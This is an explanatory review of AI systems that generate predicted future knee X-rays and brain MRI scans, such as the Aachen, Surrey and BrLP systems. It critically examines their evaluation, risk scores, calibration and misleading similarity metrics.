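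Another good control would be to show the radiologists today's X-ray as if it were the forecast. It would look realistic and match the patient's anatomy but always show no change, which would often be right because most knees are stable. If it lowered false alarms as much as the generated images did, most of the benefit would have come from reassurance.

### Who read the X-rays, and in what order

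All seven radiologists were authors of the study, according to the preprint's statement of contributions, and one had helped devise it. Even if they judged every case honestly, they may have been more willing than other doctors to trust the system, and they may have known what its images tended to look like. Either would affect their readings with the images more than their readings without them, so their authorship is a greater concern here than it would be in a simple test of radiologists' accuracy. Three of the six ophthalmologists in the eye-screening study were also authors of that study.

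The radiologists appear to have read the X-rays without the predicted images first. Han and colleagues don't report a long gap before the second reading, so memory and practice could have affected the results. Practice probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because nothing suggests that the readers learned the right answers in between. Still, varying the order between readers would have let the researchers estimate the effect of practice. A long break also helps, such as the 12 months between unaided and aided readings in a study of AI-assisted cancer detection presented in the European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session*.

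### Why the radiologists agreed more

Fleiss' kappa applies the same correction for chance to more than two readers:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is how often a pair of radiologists gives the same answer, and Pₑ is how often they would do so by chance. Chance agreement is high when most answers are "no". From the published kappas and average flagging rates, we can estimate that a pair gave the same answer for about 69% of the knees without the images and 84% with them.

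The radiologists may have agreed more because all seven had seen the same predicted X-ray, so the increase doesn't show that they had become more reliable. Suppose the software tossed a coin for each patient and showed a badly worn knee for heads and an unchanged one for tails. If every radiologist followed the image, kappa would be 1, even though their predictions would be no better than chance.

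The Aachen images were clearly better than coin tosses, since the radiologists' accuracy rose along with their agreement. But a wrong forecast can lead two doctors to the same wrong answer, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. Without the software, the seven radiologists make partly different mistakes, so a second opinion has a chance of catching one.

### Damage on the wrong side of the knee

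The knee joint has an inner and an outer compartment, and osteoarthritis often affects one more than the other. Han and colleagues found that their model sometimes drew the damage in the wrong compartment. Their supplement shows this error next to the real follow-up X-ray.

Such errors are easy to understand from how the method works. A knee with little damage today may resemble one that later wore down on the inner side and another that wore down on the outer side. If the software picks the wrong one, the patient's predicted image shows that knee's damage. Averaging the two would give mild narrowing on both sides, which might match neither outcome.

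A predicted image that shows narrowing on the wrong side of the knee can still count as a correct forecast, because it and the real follow-up might both be KL grade 3. Such an image could also have improved the radiologists' score, since their task was only to identify progressors.

Which side of the knee will be damaged matters for treatment, because some braces and operations shift weight from one compartment to the other, and shifting it the wrong way would load the part that is about to fail. A predicted future X-ray appears to show where the damage will be, which a risk score does not. A doctor might reasonably rely on that detail, but the AUC and the reader test did not measure its accuracy.

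### Images that are easier to read than real ones

Li and colleagues tested their newer system on this problem by assessing a generated image's grade separately from its anatomy. The system predicts the X-ray 12 months ahead, and they trained it partly by rewarding images that a grading network would score like the real follow-up. All five grading networks they applied got the later KL grade right more often from the generated images than from the real follow-up X-rays. One was correct for 73.7% of the generated images and 66.8% of the real ones.

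A synthetic X-ray of a future knee can't contain better evidence about the knee than a real X-ray taken at that future date. The generated images must show the grade more plainly than real anatomy does, partly because the generator receives the current grade as an input. Li and colleagues therefore treat the result as consistency with the graders, not as proof of clinical superiority. They warn that a grading network can give an image the intended grade even when the shape of the joint is unreliable.

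The generated images were much less accurate for knees that got worse. A separate grading network gave the correct follow-up grade to 30.8% of those images, compared with 71.9% for stable knees. Any rise in the KL grade counted as progression, so these results are not comparable with the Aachen results. Li and colleagues also tested the current X-ray, unchanged, as a forecast. By an automated measure of joint narrowing, it was closer to the real follow-up X-ray than the images from five of the seven generators they compared. The Aachen system was not among the seven.

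Doctors can also find generated images easier to read than real ones. *PIE* (2023) presents software that edits chest X-rays step by step to simulate worsening disease, and reports a survey of 35 physicians and radiologists with an average of 14.4 years' experience. They named the disease more accurately in generated X-rays than in real ones, scoring 0.549 against 0.455 on a measure that combines missed findings and false alarms. The researchers suggest that the editing may make the signs of disease more obvious. The doctors also agreed, with a probability of 76.2%, that the simulated progressions fitted their expectations. This measures plausibility, so an exaggerated textbook progression would probably score well even if no patient's disease followed that course.

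### What later studies have asked doctors

No later study seems to have repeated the Aachen test with outside radiologists or added the missing comparisons. Li and colleagues list reader studies as future work. The closest recent example, *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport* (2026), describes a method that generates present scans rather than future ones. It shows how a patient's scans would look after an injection of contrast agent, a substance that makes some tissues stand out. Readers compared the synthetic images with the real ones and judged in 30% of assessments that relying on the synthetic version would have led to a major change in the patient's management.

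The same study showed readers maps of where the synthetic image was uncertain. With these maps, readers said they would avoid or postpone the real injection in 64% of cases. The maps gave them information they could act on in 49% of evaluations. These figures reflect stated intentions, but they concern a decision a doctor might actually make.

Researchers could ask the same question about future knees. The Osteoarthritis Initiative already has the real eight-year X-rays, so radiologists could choose a treatment after seeing the predicted X-ray and choose again after seeing the real one. A prediction that showed damage on the wrong side of the joint would then count as an error whenever it changed the treatment, even if its KL grade was correct.

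## Future knee X-rays with landmarks: the Surrey system

In September 2025, researchers at the University of Surrey in England presented another program that generates a patient's future knee X-ray, this time 12 months ahead. Like the Aachen system, it gives a risk score, but it also marks 16 landmarks on the surfaces of the joint. David Butler, Adrian Hilton and Gustavo Carneiro describe it in *Risk Estimation of Knee Osteoarthritis Progression via Predictive Multi-task Modelling*. The university's press release, *AI predicts future X-rays to help osteoarthritis patients and their doctors*, says the landmarks make the system easier for clinicians to understand and trust. Whether clinicians should trust it depends on how it produces the X-ray, the score and the landmarks.

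### Compressing the X-ray and drawing the next one

The team used 47,027 X-rays from the same American study that the Aachen group used. They trained the system on images from 3,772 participants and tested the final version on images from 512 others.

The first network, a VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder), compresses the X-ray. Its encoder turns the image into a smaller grid in latent space, and its decoder turns the grid back into an image. If the compression factor of 8 applies to each side, an X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The network also replaces the contents of each cell with the closest of 256 stored patterns.

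Compression can lose the small bony spurs and slight narrowing that decide a KL grade, because they take up few pixels. The team therefore trained the encoder together with a grading network, so that losing information about the grade counted as an error.

The second network is a diffusion model, which learns to make images by removing noise. During training, the software takes the latent form z of a real X-ray from 12 months later and mixes it with random noise ε:

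noisy version = αz + σε

The numbers α and σ set the proportions, and their squares add up to 1. Over 1,000 steps, the mixture goes from almost all image to almost all noise. The network receives the noisy version and the latent form of the earlier X-ray, and learns to estimate this combination of noise and image:

v = αε − σz

From v, the software can recover the image:

z = α × noisy version − σv

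If z is a single number, 2, and ε is −1, α is 0.8 and σ is 0.6, then the noisy version is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, and v is −0.8 − 1.2 = −2.0. The last formula then gives 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, the original value. In practice the network can only estimate v, and the earlier X-ray helps it do so.

A new patient has no later X-ray, so the software starts from pure noise. Guided by today's X-ray, the network removes the noise in 100 steps to produce the latent form of a possible future knee. The decoder turns this into the picture. Different starting noise would give a somewhat different knee, so the doctor sees only one of many possible futures.

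The Aachen system took its predicted change from the most similar earlier patient, whereas the diffusion model learns from all the training pairs. The Surrey system is also more practical, because it makes a forecast in 2.7 seconds instead of 23.6 and has 35 million weights instead of 215 million.

### Turning two grades into a risk

Two grading networks calculate the risk. One estimates the probability of each KL grade from the latent form of today's X-ray, and the other does the same from the predicted latent form. The team trained the second on generated examples, each labelled with the grade that the real knee received a year later. The risk is the probability that the later grade is higher:

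risk = sum of p₀(c) × p₁₂(k) over all pairs in which k is greater than c

Here c is a possible grade today and k is a possible grade in 12 months.

| | Today: grade 2 | Today: grade 3 | Later: grade 2 | Later: grade 3 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First knee | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Second knee | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The only possible rise is from grade 2 to grade 3, so each calculation has one term. The second knee has the same probabilities at both dates, but its calculated risk is 25% because uncertainty about the current grade is counted as risk of progression. If the networks couldn't distinguish between the five grades and gave each a probability of 0.2 at both dates, ten of the 25 possible pairs would be rises, and the risk would be 40%, the same as for the first knee. A doctor who sees 40% can't tell whether it reflects predicted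 wear or uncertainty about the joint's current condition.

This happens because the formula treats the two grades as independent, like two rolls of a die. A knee at grade 3 today will almost certainly not be at grade 2 next year, but the formula gives the second knee a 25% chance of that improvement. A peer reviewer of *Risk Estimation of Knee Osteoarthritis Progression via Predictive Multi-task Modelling* objected that doctors generally consider such damage irreversible. The authors replied that future work would explore ways to rule out a fall in grade. Another remedy would be to let a radiologist enter today's grade. The first knee's risk would then be 0.5 if she entered grade 2, and zero if she entered grade 3.

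The training data have a related problem. When a knee's recorded grade fell over a year, the team assumed a grading error and counted the knee as stable. Such errors must sometimes raise a grade too, but the team still counted those knees as having progressed.

The scores may also be too high. The team trained the grading networks on small batches balanced between knees that got worse and knees that did not. Balancing helps a network learn to predict a rare outcome, but it also made worsening knees much more common in training than they would be in a clinic. The paper doesn't report whether, for example, about 40% of the knees with a score of 40% got worse.

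### Where the AUC of 0.71 comes from

The final system had an AUC of 0.71 for predicting any rise in KL grade within 12 months. The team reached it in stages.

| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| Grading networks applied to the latent forms | 0.57 |
| Grading included when training the compression | 0.60 |
| Further training of the grading networks | 0.63 |
| Training them to place landmarks as well | 0.65 |
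| Enlarging the latent form of today's X-ray | 0.71 |
| For comparison: real later X-ray instead of a predicted one | 0.75 |

Learning to place landmarks raised the AUC by 0.02. The largest gain, 0.06, came from doubling the width and height of the latent form of today's X-ray by filling in values between the existing ones, which adds no information about the patient. Without this step, the system would have scored below the 0.69 that the paper gives for the Aachen system.

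Enlargement improved some forecasts and worsened others.

| | Knees that stayed the same | Knees that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Lower grades | Better (0 to 0, 1 to 1) | Worse (0 to 1, 1 to 2) |
| Higher grades | Worse (3 to 3, 4 to 4) | Better (2 to 3, 3 to 4) |

The authors suspect that enlargement distorts the apparent width of the joint gap, while bony spurs and dense bone depend more on texture and brightness. The same pattern would also appear if enlargement simply lowered the risk scores of healthy knees and raised those of worn ones, regardless of how each knee later changed. That would increase the AUC if worn knees progress more often, but it wouldn't help a doctor tell which of two similar knees will deteriorate. In either case, the forecasts became less accurate for early progression. The paper's introduction stresses early diagnosis because treatment can then alter the course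 of the disease.

The lead over the Aachen system is small and hard to interpret. The paper doesn't state whether 0.69 is the published Aachen result or a new measurement. The published result counted only knees that rose by more than one grade, which is a different task. The paper also gives no confidence interval. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.71 measured on 200 progressors would have a margin of error of about 0.04.

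Forecasting is not the only source of error. Even with the real later X-ray in place of the forecast, the AUC was only 0.75, because the grading networks make mistakes at both dates and the recorded grades also contain errors. The version that scored 0.75 lacked the later improvements, so this result does not show that the forecasts are nearly as good as real later X-rays. A fairer test would give the final grading networks the latent form of the real later X-ray.

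The team also trained a network to predict next year's grade directly from today's X-ray, without generating an image. Its average AUC across the five grades was 0.84. This task is easier, because most knees keep the same grade for a year and a network can do well mainly by recognising today's grade. But the team could have used this network's probabilities in the risk formula in place of those from the predicted knee. The paper also doesn't report that comparison, so it isn't clear that generating a future X-ray improved the risk score at all.

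Wu, Hu and colleagues in Sydney made a comparison of this kind with their own diffusion forecaster in *Identity-Consistent Diffusion Network for Grading Knee Osteoarthritis Progression in Radiographic Imaging*. They predicted the grade 12 months ahead, first from today's X-ray alone and then from today's X-ray and a generated one. Across five types of grading network, adding the generated image raised accuracy by between 0.3 and 1.9 percentage points. The best accuracy was 66.8%. In their data, 93.85% of knees kept the same grade for the year, so a doctor who copied today's recorded grade would have been right far more often, though the networks were not given that grade and had to work it out from the image.

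### Flags in a clinic

The conference paper also reports a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.51, which the authors added after a reviewer asked for measures besides AUC. The table applies these figures to 1,000 knees, assuming 100 will get worse within a year.

| | Gets worse | Does not get worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 83 | 441 | 524 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 459 | 476 |

The system flags more than half of the knees, and only about 16% of those get worse, compared with 10% of all the knees, so a flag gives the doctor little information. The absence of a flag is more informative, because only 17 of the 476 unflagged knees (3.6%) get worse. At this threshold, the system seems better suited to identifying patients who can wait longer for their next X-ray than to warning patients that their knees will get worse.

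The assumed 10% is probably too high for a single year. Wu and colleagues found that the grade changed in 6.15% of 7,923 knees, including any decreases. At that rate, the system would flag 51 of every 1,000 knees correctly and 460 falsely, so nine in ten flags would be wrong.

The paper's third figure, an F1 score of 0.55, suggests that the test itself was much less demanding. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, which here is the share of flagged knees that get worse:

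F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

For the 1,000 knees in the table, F1 would be about 0.27. With the reported sensitivity and specificity, it reaches 0.55 only if about 29% of the knees get worse. Either the test set contained a far higher proportion of worsening knees than a clinic would see, or the team calculated F1 differently, and the paper doesn't specify which.

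Even a weak flag could be useful in research. Borfitz (2025) reports in *People-Friendly AI Tool Depicts Progression of Osteoarthritis* that industry sponsors are interested in using the system in drug trials. In the example, a trial that needed 100 worsening knees would have to enrol about 630 flagged knees instead of 1,000 unselected ones. A false alarm matters less in a trial than in a consultation, provided the treatment is safe.

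### What the sixteen points show

The landmarks lie along the surfaces of the joint. The data included their positions for 748 X-rays, less than 2% of the collection. The team added layers to the grading network to place the landmarks. These layers use soft-argmax to turn each probability map into a position, as the skull X-ray programs do.

According to the University of Surrey, the points add transparency by showing "which areas the AI is monitoring for changes". This describes what a heat map is supposed to do. The 16 points mark the same anatomy on every knee, healthy or worn, because the team trained the network to put them there. If the risk score depended on bone density, or on a marker in the corner of the X-ray, the points would still lie along the joint. An article on SciTechDaily quotes a claim that the extra visibility helps clinicians identify high-risk patients sooner, but no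 study has tested this with clinicians.

The picture, the points and the later grade all come from the predicted latent form, but none of them is calculated from another. If a doctor moved a point or noticed that the picture was blurred, the risk score would stay the same. The points did affect the score indirectly, because learning to place them changed the network's weights during training. They are therefore useful to the developer, but they don't explain an individual patient's result.

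The score and the picture could even disagree, because the second grading network learned from generated latent forms and might respond to a pattern in them that is too faint to see in the decoded picture. A related experiment by Li and colleagues suggests this could happen. They trained a generator using feedback from one type of grading network, and a separate network of the same type then gave the correct later grade to 88.4% of the generated X-rays but only 59.4% of the real ones. The generated images also looked less like real X-rays than those made with a different type of grading network.

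In an interview with Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, Carneiro and Butler call the points "biomarkers" that help doctors measure whether the condition will worsen. A biomarker is a measurable sign of disease. The distance between opposite points could be one, but the position of a single point is not. The software could, for example, predict that the gap on the inner side will shrink from 4.1 to 3.6 millimetres, and a doctor could check this against the picture. The paper presents no such measurements. The points also don't mark dense bone or outline the bony spurs, although the KL grade depends on both as well as on the gap.

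Butler makes a more modest argument in the interview with Borfitz, that if the points don't match the image, something has gone wrong. This is a sensible way to catch a point that is plainly off the bone, but it is much weaker than the same check on a skull X-ray. There the doctor compares the points with the patient's actual anatomy, while here she compares them with a predicted image made from the same numbers as the points. If the system predicted narrowing on the wrong side of the knee, the points would probably still fit the incorrect surfaces quite well.

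The paper doesn't report how far the points are from their correct positions. The gap in a knee is only a few millimetres wide, so a small error could look like a year of disease or hide one. The paper also gives no range of uncertainty for the points, the picture or the risk score, and reports no test with clinicians. All three peer reviewers recommended acceptance, and none asked for any of these.

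Some of the university's other claims are less exact than the paper. The press release says the team trained the system on nearly 50,000 X-rays from almost 5,000 patients, but those totals include the patients set aside for checking and testing it. It also says the system outperforms comparable tools, although the paper compares the system's risk score with that of only one other system.

### The case for showing patients their future knee

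Carneiro told Borfitz that patients who need treatment often can't appreciate the consequences of doing nothing, and that the two X-rays help the doctor start that conversation. He said the aim was to involve both patient and doctor in accepting the diagnosis and the treatment the doctor wants to prescribe. Butler told Tech Briefs that doctors would still have their own opinion, but would have more information. The argument has some merit, because a KL grade means nothing to most patients and a percentage may not mean much more, but anyone can see that a gap has narrowed.

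Patients whose forecasts are wrong would also find the picture persuasive. In the example of 1,000 knees, 441 of the 524 flagged ones do not get worse within the year. If the predicted X-rays of those 441 knees show damage, some patients might accept an operation or a drug because of a change that was not going to happen in that time. A doctor could reduce this risk by telling patients how often knees with similar scores had got worse, but would need better evidence about the scores than the paper provides.

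The picture also doesn't show what would happen if the patient did nothing. The training data come from an observational study whose participants could receive ordinary medical care, so the system learned from a mix of treated and untreated knees. It has no information about what treatment a new patient will have. For the same reason, it can't show whether a treatment will work, although Carneiro suggested this use to Tech Briefs. In his interview with Borfitz, he called comparing treatments a long-term goal.

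*Medical world models* (2026), a review of systems that simulate disease, describes what a predicted scan would need to support such reasoning. The change it shows must be plausible over the stated time, the forecast must be clinically calibrated, and the image must change with treatment. Otherwise, according to the review, the result may be visual extrapolation instead of a simulation of the disease. The AUC and two example knees in the Surrey paper provide some evidence on the first condition, but the paper has none on the others.

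### Other diffusion forecasts and the next version

A diffusion model that starts from noise can produce a realistic image of a knee that is slightly different from the patient's. To address this, Wu and colleagues train a separate network to recognise individual knees. It learns to give similar codes to X-rays of the same knee and different codes to X-rays of different knees. The diffusion model uses the code as a guide. When the researchers left this part out, the predicted images were less useful for grading. They consider image quality a major limitation and advise care before any clinical use, because generative models can invent details.

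Li and colleagues' system keeps more of the original image, including most of the anatomy, because it adds only limited noise to the latent form of today's X-ray and removes it in a single step. Among knees that got worse, an automated score for joint narrowing differed by an average of 0.154 between the generated and real later X-rays, compared with 0.246 when today's X-ray was used as the forecast. This is some evidence that a generated image can capture real narrowing, although another program in the same comparison did slightly better, at 0.138.

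*Temporal Evolution of Knee Osteoarthritis* (2024) describes software that stretches and bends an existing X-ray instead of drawing a new one. By averaging the deformations it has learned, the software can show a healthy knee passing through every KL grade from 0 to 4. A doctor could use the sequence to explain what the grades look like, but it shows a typical course of the disease and doesn't predict whether or when a given patient will follow it.

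Li and colleagues note that researchers have judged the Surrey system mainly by its risk score and by how the images look. They recommend using landmarks to measure anatomical change directly. To do this, researchers could place the Surrey points on both the predicted X-ray and the real one taken a year later, then compare the gaps on each side of the joint. This would show whether the system had drawn the damage on the correct side, which the KL grade does not show.

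Carneiro told Tech Briefs that the next version of the Surrey system would replace the landmark points with a map of the regions likely to get worse within a year. A later X-ray could at least confirm or refute that prediction. He also hoped to add information about the patient and to forecast two or three years ahead, but said the team would have to communicate the growing uncertainty to doctors really well. In November 2025, the researchers planned to submit a journal article by the end of the year and had not yet started working with doctors on the choice of a 12-month forecast. By December 2026, neither a follow-up paper nor a clinician study seems to have appeared. The conference's page for the original paper lists no public code, so another group would have to rebuild the system before testing it on its own patients.

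## Predicted brain scans and the range of possible futures

Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain over many years, and ordinary ageing does so more slowly. Doctors can measure the loss with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The hippocampus, a structure essential for memory on each side of the brain, shrinks early. The lateral ventricles, spaces filled with fluid, expand as the tissue around them disappears. Several research groups have built software that uses a brain scan to produce an image of how the same brain might look some years later. Like the two knee programs, this software usually shows a single future.

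Puglisi, Alexander and Ravì (2025) describe one such system, BrLP, in *Brain Latent Progression*. They developed it with 11,730 scans from 2,805 people, some healthy and some with memory problems or Alzheimer's disease, and tested it again on 2,257 scans from 962 people in a separate study.

### How BrLP draws a future brain

BrLP needs a scan and the patient's age, sex and cognitive status. The status can be normal, mild cognitive impairment (MCI) or Alzheimer's disease. The user also chooses the age at which to predict the patient's brain scan. An encoder compresses the scan from about 2.2 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) to 15,360 numbers.

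A separate model then predicts the volumes of five parts of the brain, including the hippocampus and the ventricles, at the later age. If the patient has had only one scan, the model is a regression on her current volumes, age, sex and cognitive status. If she has had several, it fits a curve to the volumes from her own scans.

The picture comes from a diffusion model. Like the Surrey system, it starts from random noise, which it removes in 25 steps. The later age, the cognitive status and the predicted volumes guide every step, while another network keeps the result close to the patient's own anatomy. Changing her status from normal to Alzheimer's disease should therefore lower the predicted volume of the hippocampus, and the diffusion model should draw a smaller hippocampus.

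In practice the diagnosis has a weak effect on BrLP's predictions. When Puglisi and colleagues labelled patients with Alzheimer's disease as healthy in the model's input, the average error in the volume of the hippocampus rose only from 0.031% to 0.035% of brain volume. Wan, Jafrasteh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Guided Latent Diffusion for Brain MRI Progression Modeling*, report that their system responds between 3.5 and 31.5 times as strongly as BrLP to such inputs. A stronger response isn't necessarily more accurate, but they also report volume errors 15 to 20% lower in key regions.

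BrLP also takes the patient's final cognitive status as given. But a doctor doesn't know whether a patient with MCI will have dementia in five years, and may want the forecast partly to find out.

### Errors in the volume of brain regions

Puglisi and colleagues measured brain regions in the predicted scans and in the real later ones. The table gives the average error, as a percentage of total brain volume, when BrLP started from one scan.

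| Region | Healthy | MCI | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.031 |
| Amygdala | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| Lateral ventricles | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.364 |
| Thalamus | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.027 |

These errors look tiny because the regions are small. If the two hippocampi make up about 0.5% of the brain, an error of 0.031% of brain volume is about 6% of their volume. The errors for the hippocampus, amygdala and ventricles are nearly twice as large in Alzheimer's disease as in healthy people, and Puglisi and colleagues think BrLP probably underestimates how fast the disease progresses. They don't report the errors from predicting no change in volume, so the table can't show how much more accurate BrLP is than that.

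### Why one patient has many possible futures

Two people can have nearly identical scans today and very different ones in five years. One may have a faster form of the disease that an ordinary MRI doesn't reveal, or may have a stroke next year. The forecast should therefore be a range of scans, some more likely than others.

Suppose a patient's hippocampus is equally likely to shrink by 2% or by 10%. The average is 6%, which matches neither outcome. A doctor who sees a predicted scan with 6% shrinkage might plan for moderate decline, although the patient will either stay nearly stable or get much worse.

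Common measures of accuracy favour the average anyway. A forecast of 6% is always wrong by 4 percentage points, so its squared error is 16. A forecast that picks 2% or 10% at random is exactly right half the time and wrong by 8 points otherwise, so its squared error averages 32. If the software averages m random forecasts, and they vary as much as the real outcomes do, the expected squared error is:

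variance × (1 + 1/m)

The variance here is 16, so the error is 24 for two forecasts and 16.25 for 64.

BrLP averages 64 generations, each from different starting noise, mainly to make a series of forecasts progress smoothly. Without averaging, a ventricle might look larger at 74 than at 75. *Enhancing Spatiotemporal Disease Progression Models via Latent Diffusion and Prior Knowledge* (2024), an earlier paper on BrLP, reports that slight reversals still occur in people over 90, who were rare in the data.

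Averaging 64 generations instead of two reduced BrLP's squared error by 7%. It should have fallen by about a third, according to the formula, if the generations had varied as much as real futures do. Averaging can't remove some of the remaining error, which comes from compression and differences between scanning sessions. But the generations also vary too little, because the design gives all 64 the same predicted volumes. For the patient in the example, a regression would tend to predict a loss of 6%, and the software would steer every generation towards that figure.

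BrLP averages the compressed versions of several predicted scans, then decodes the average into one scan. That scan can look sharp even where it is a compromise between differing predictions. If BrLP averaged the finished images instead, the edges of the ventricles would blur wherever the predictions differed, and a doctor might take the blur as a sign of uncertainty.

### Four ways to show the forecast

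Here is how the same patient's forecast would look in four displays, assuming that the software generated both outcomes equally often.

| Display | What the doctor sees | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| One generation | A loss of 2% or 10%, at random | The other outcome |
| Average | A loss of 6% | Both outcomes |
| Four generations | Usually a mixture of 2% and 10% | One outcome, for one patient in eight |
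| Average with a map of the spread | A loss of 6%, with strong colour over the hippocampus | That there are two separate outcomes |

Showing several generated scans is the most informative of these options, but four would be too few to reliably reveal a rare outcome. If severe shrinkage had a probability of 10%, there would be about a 66% chance that none of the four showed it. The software could instead generate several hundred scans, then show a mild, a moderate and a severe example along with how often each kind occurred.

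A map of the spread colours each voxel by how much the predicted scans differ there. It draws attention to the parts of the brain where the prediction is uncertain, and in the study of synthetic contrast scans described earlier, readers found such maps useful in about half of their evaluations. But the map treats each voxel separately. If the hippocampus and the ventricles are both strongly coloured, a doctor can't tell whether they would change together or independently.

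BrLP calculates the spread of the compressed numbers and reduces it to a single figure for the whole brain. Puglisi and colleagues plan to extend this to individual voxels. For now, a doctor could take a high figure as a reason to distrust the forecast, but she could not tell from it which part to distrust.

### Why copying today's scan scores well

Researchers often judge a predicted scan with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of two images. Identical images score 1. The index is a poor test of a forecast when most of the brain stays the same.

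In a hypothetical brain of 1,000 cells, ten change over two years. Software that copies today's scan, without forecasting any change, gets 990 cells right, or 99%. A forecast that correctly predicts five of the ten changes but wrongly alters 20 other cells scores lower, at 97.5%.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Progression as Latent Drift*, note that disease may account for less than 1% of the variation in a brain scan over one year. *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures* (2026) used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to match scans from the same person, with perfect accuracy in people with normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. SSIM evidently responds much more to differences between people than to changes in one person's brain over time.

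This affects training as well as testing. If the software learns by reducing its error over the whole scan, it improves most by reproducing anatomy that doesn't change. Feng and colleagues call the result identity collapse. In their comparison, CycleGAN's predicted scans had the highest SSIM, at 0.961, but its predicted changes scored only 0.771 against the real ones. Their own system, which predicts the change instead of the whole scan, scored 0.948 for scans and 0.820 for changes. BrLP scored 0.857 and 0.806.

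SSIM also barely reflected the errors that Puglisi and colleagues found. BrLP scored 0.916 for healthy people and 0.910 for people with Alzheimer's disease, although its hippocampal error was almost twice as large for those with the disease. Giving BrLP the wrong diagnosis didn't change its score. Another program, CounterSynth, had a lower SSIM than BrLP for patients with Alzheimer's disease (0.838 against 0.910) but predicted the volume of the hippocampus more accurately.

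A simple remedy is to include today's scan in the comparison as if it were a forecast, as Li and colleagues did for knees. *Individualized multi-horizon MRI trajectory prediction for Alzheimer's Disease* (2024) uses this baseline for brains, but the BrLP tables do not include it. The baseline can be hard to beat. *Temporal Flow Matching for Learning Spatio-Temporal Trajectories in 4D Longitudinal Medical Imaging* (2025) tested it on heart, stroke and brain tumour scans. On the heart scans, repeating the last image gave an SSIM of 0.933, compared with 0.945 for the paper's own method and between 0.301 and 0.528 for three networks designed to predict video. On the brain tumour scans, the paper's method scored 0.897 and the baseline 0.893, a smaller difference than the variation between the method's own training runs.

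### Comparing predicted change with actual change

A better test subtracts today's scan from both the forecast and the real later scan, then calculates how closely the two maps of change agree:

r = correlation of (forecast − today's scan) with (later scan − today's scan)

The correlation is 1 if the two maps have exactly the same pattern, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

*Forecasting Future Anatomies* (Farki, Moradi and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to two-year forecasts from five types of network. *Covariate-Conditioned One-Step Diffusion for Multi-Horizon 3D Brain MRI Prediction* (Shiferaw, Farki and colleagues, 2026) applied it to forecasts of two to ten years. Both studies predicted maps of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cells, instead of ordinary scans.

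| Forecast | SSIM | Correlation of predicted and actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Farki, network with the highest SSIM, 2 years | 0.990 | 0.241 |
| Farki, network with the best change score, 2 years | 0.987 | 0.253 |
| Shiferaw, 2 years | 0.982 | 0.444 |
| Shiferaw, 10 years | 0.975 | 0.582 |

A correlation of 0.25 means that the predicted pattern accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the measured change. The newer system does much better, but it used finer maps and different test participants, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Part of the measured change is scanner noise, which no software could predict.

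Shiferaw and colleagues found that SSIM fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, while the correlation rose. They suggest that the pattern of damage becomes clearer over time even though errors in its extent get larger. A doctor who relied on SSIM would think the two-year forecasts were the best.

A high correlation can also hide errors in the amount of change. Suppose three regions shrink by 2%, 4% and 6%, and the software predicts 1%, 2% and 3%. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the software predicted only half of the shrinkage. Researchers therefore need to compare the amounts as well. Feng and colleagues did this by dividing the predicted change by the actual change in three parts of the brain. For their system, the ratios were between 0.93 and 1.18.

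Noise in today's scan can also inflate the correlation, because both subtractions use that scan. If a voxel should read 50 but noise makes it 53, it will probably read about 50 next time, an apparent change of −3. Software that only smooths away the noise would also output 50 and so appear to predict the change correctly, although no tissue was lost. A smoothed copy of today's scan would be a useful extra baseline, but neither Farki and colleagues nor Shiferaw and colleagues report one.

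Puglisi and colleagues ran a more practical test, using BrLP to pick out the people whose hippocampus would shrink fastest over two years. Drug trials want such patients because a treatment's effect is hard to see in someone who is barely declining. In 154 people from the main data, BrLP identified 20.5% more fast decliners than random selection did. A plain regression that predicted hippocampal volume without generating a scan identified 25.7% more. In 165 people from the outside study, the figures were 15.3% and 18.8%. The researchers stress that BrLP's result fell by fewer percentage points on the outside data, but both methods lost about a quarter of their advantage, and the regression did better on both datasets without generating a scan.

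### Whether the stated uncertainty is right

A forecast range needs to be tested for calibration, which means checking whether outcomes fall inside it as often as they should. The software could generate 64 scans for each of 100 patients, measure the volume of the hippocampus in every scan, and discard each patient's six lowest and six highest values. The remaining range covers 52 of the 64 values, or 81%. If the forecasts are calibrated, about 81 of the 100 patients' actual volumes will fall within their ranges. If only 40 do, the ranges are too narrow.

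Puglisi and colleagues instead tested whether BrLP's uncertainty measure rises with the length of the forecast and with its error. It rises with both, so it could help a doctor decide which forecasts to trust least. But the pattern would be the same if every patient's uncertainty were ten times larger, so the test can't show whether any stated range would be wide enough.

### Invented and missing anatomy

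A predicted scan can look real and still contain anatomical errors. Wan and colleagues cite work by Jafrasteh and colleagues, who found that synthetic brain scans of almost perfect visual quality can have subtle errors that are difficult to detect, both for experts and with the usual image scores. Their remedy is to measure the volumes of brain regions in the synthetic scans and compare them with those in real scans.

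Such measurements have exposed large errors. CounterSynth was more accurate than BrLP for the hippocampus in Alzheimer's disease. But for the thalamus, which a doctor might not think to check, its average error across all patients was 0.127% of brain volume, more than four times BrLP's 0.029%.

A forecast zero years ahead can reveal invented changes, because no time has passed and any difference from today's scan comes from the software. *BrainG3N* (2026) subtracts such a forecast from its later ones to separate the effect of elapsed time from the noise of image generation. In its two examples, the remaining differences grew with the length of the forecast and lay mostly along the brain's surface and the ventricles, where ageing would be expected to show. A clinical display could make the same subtraction so that doctors would not mistake the software's noise for disease.

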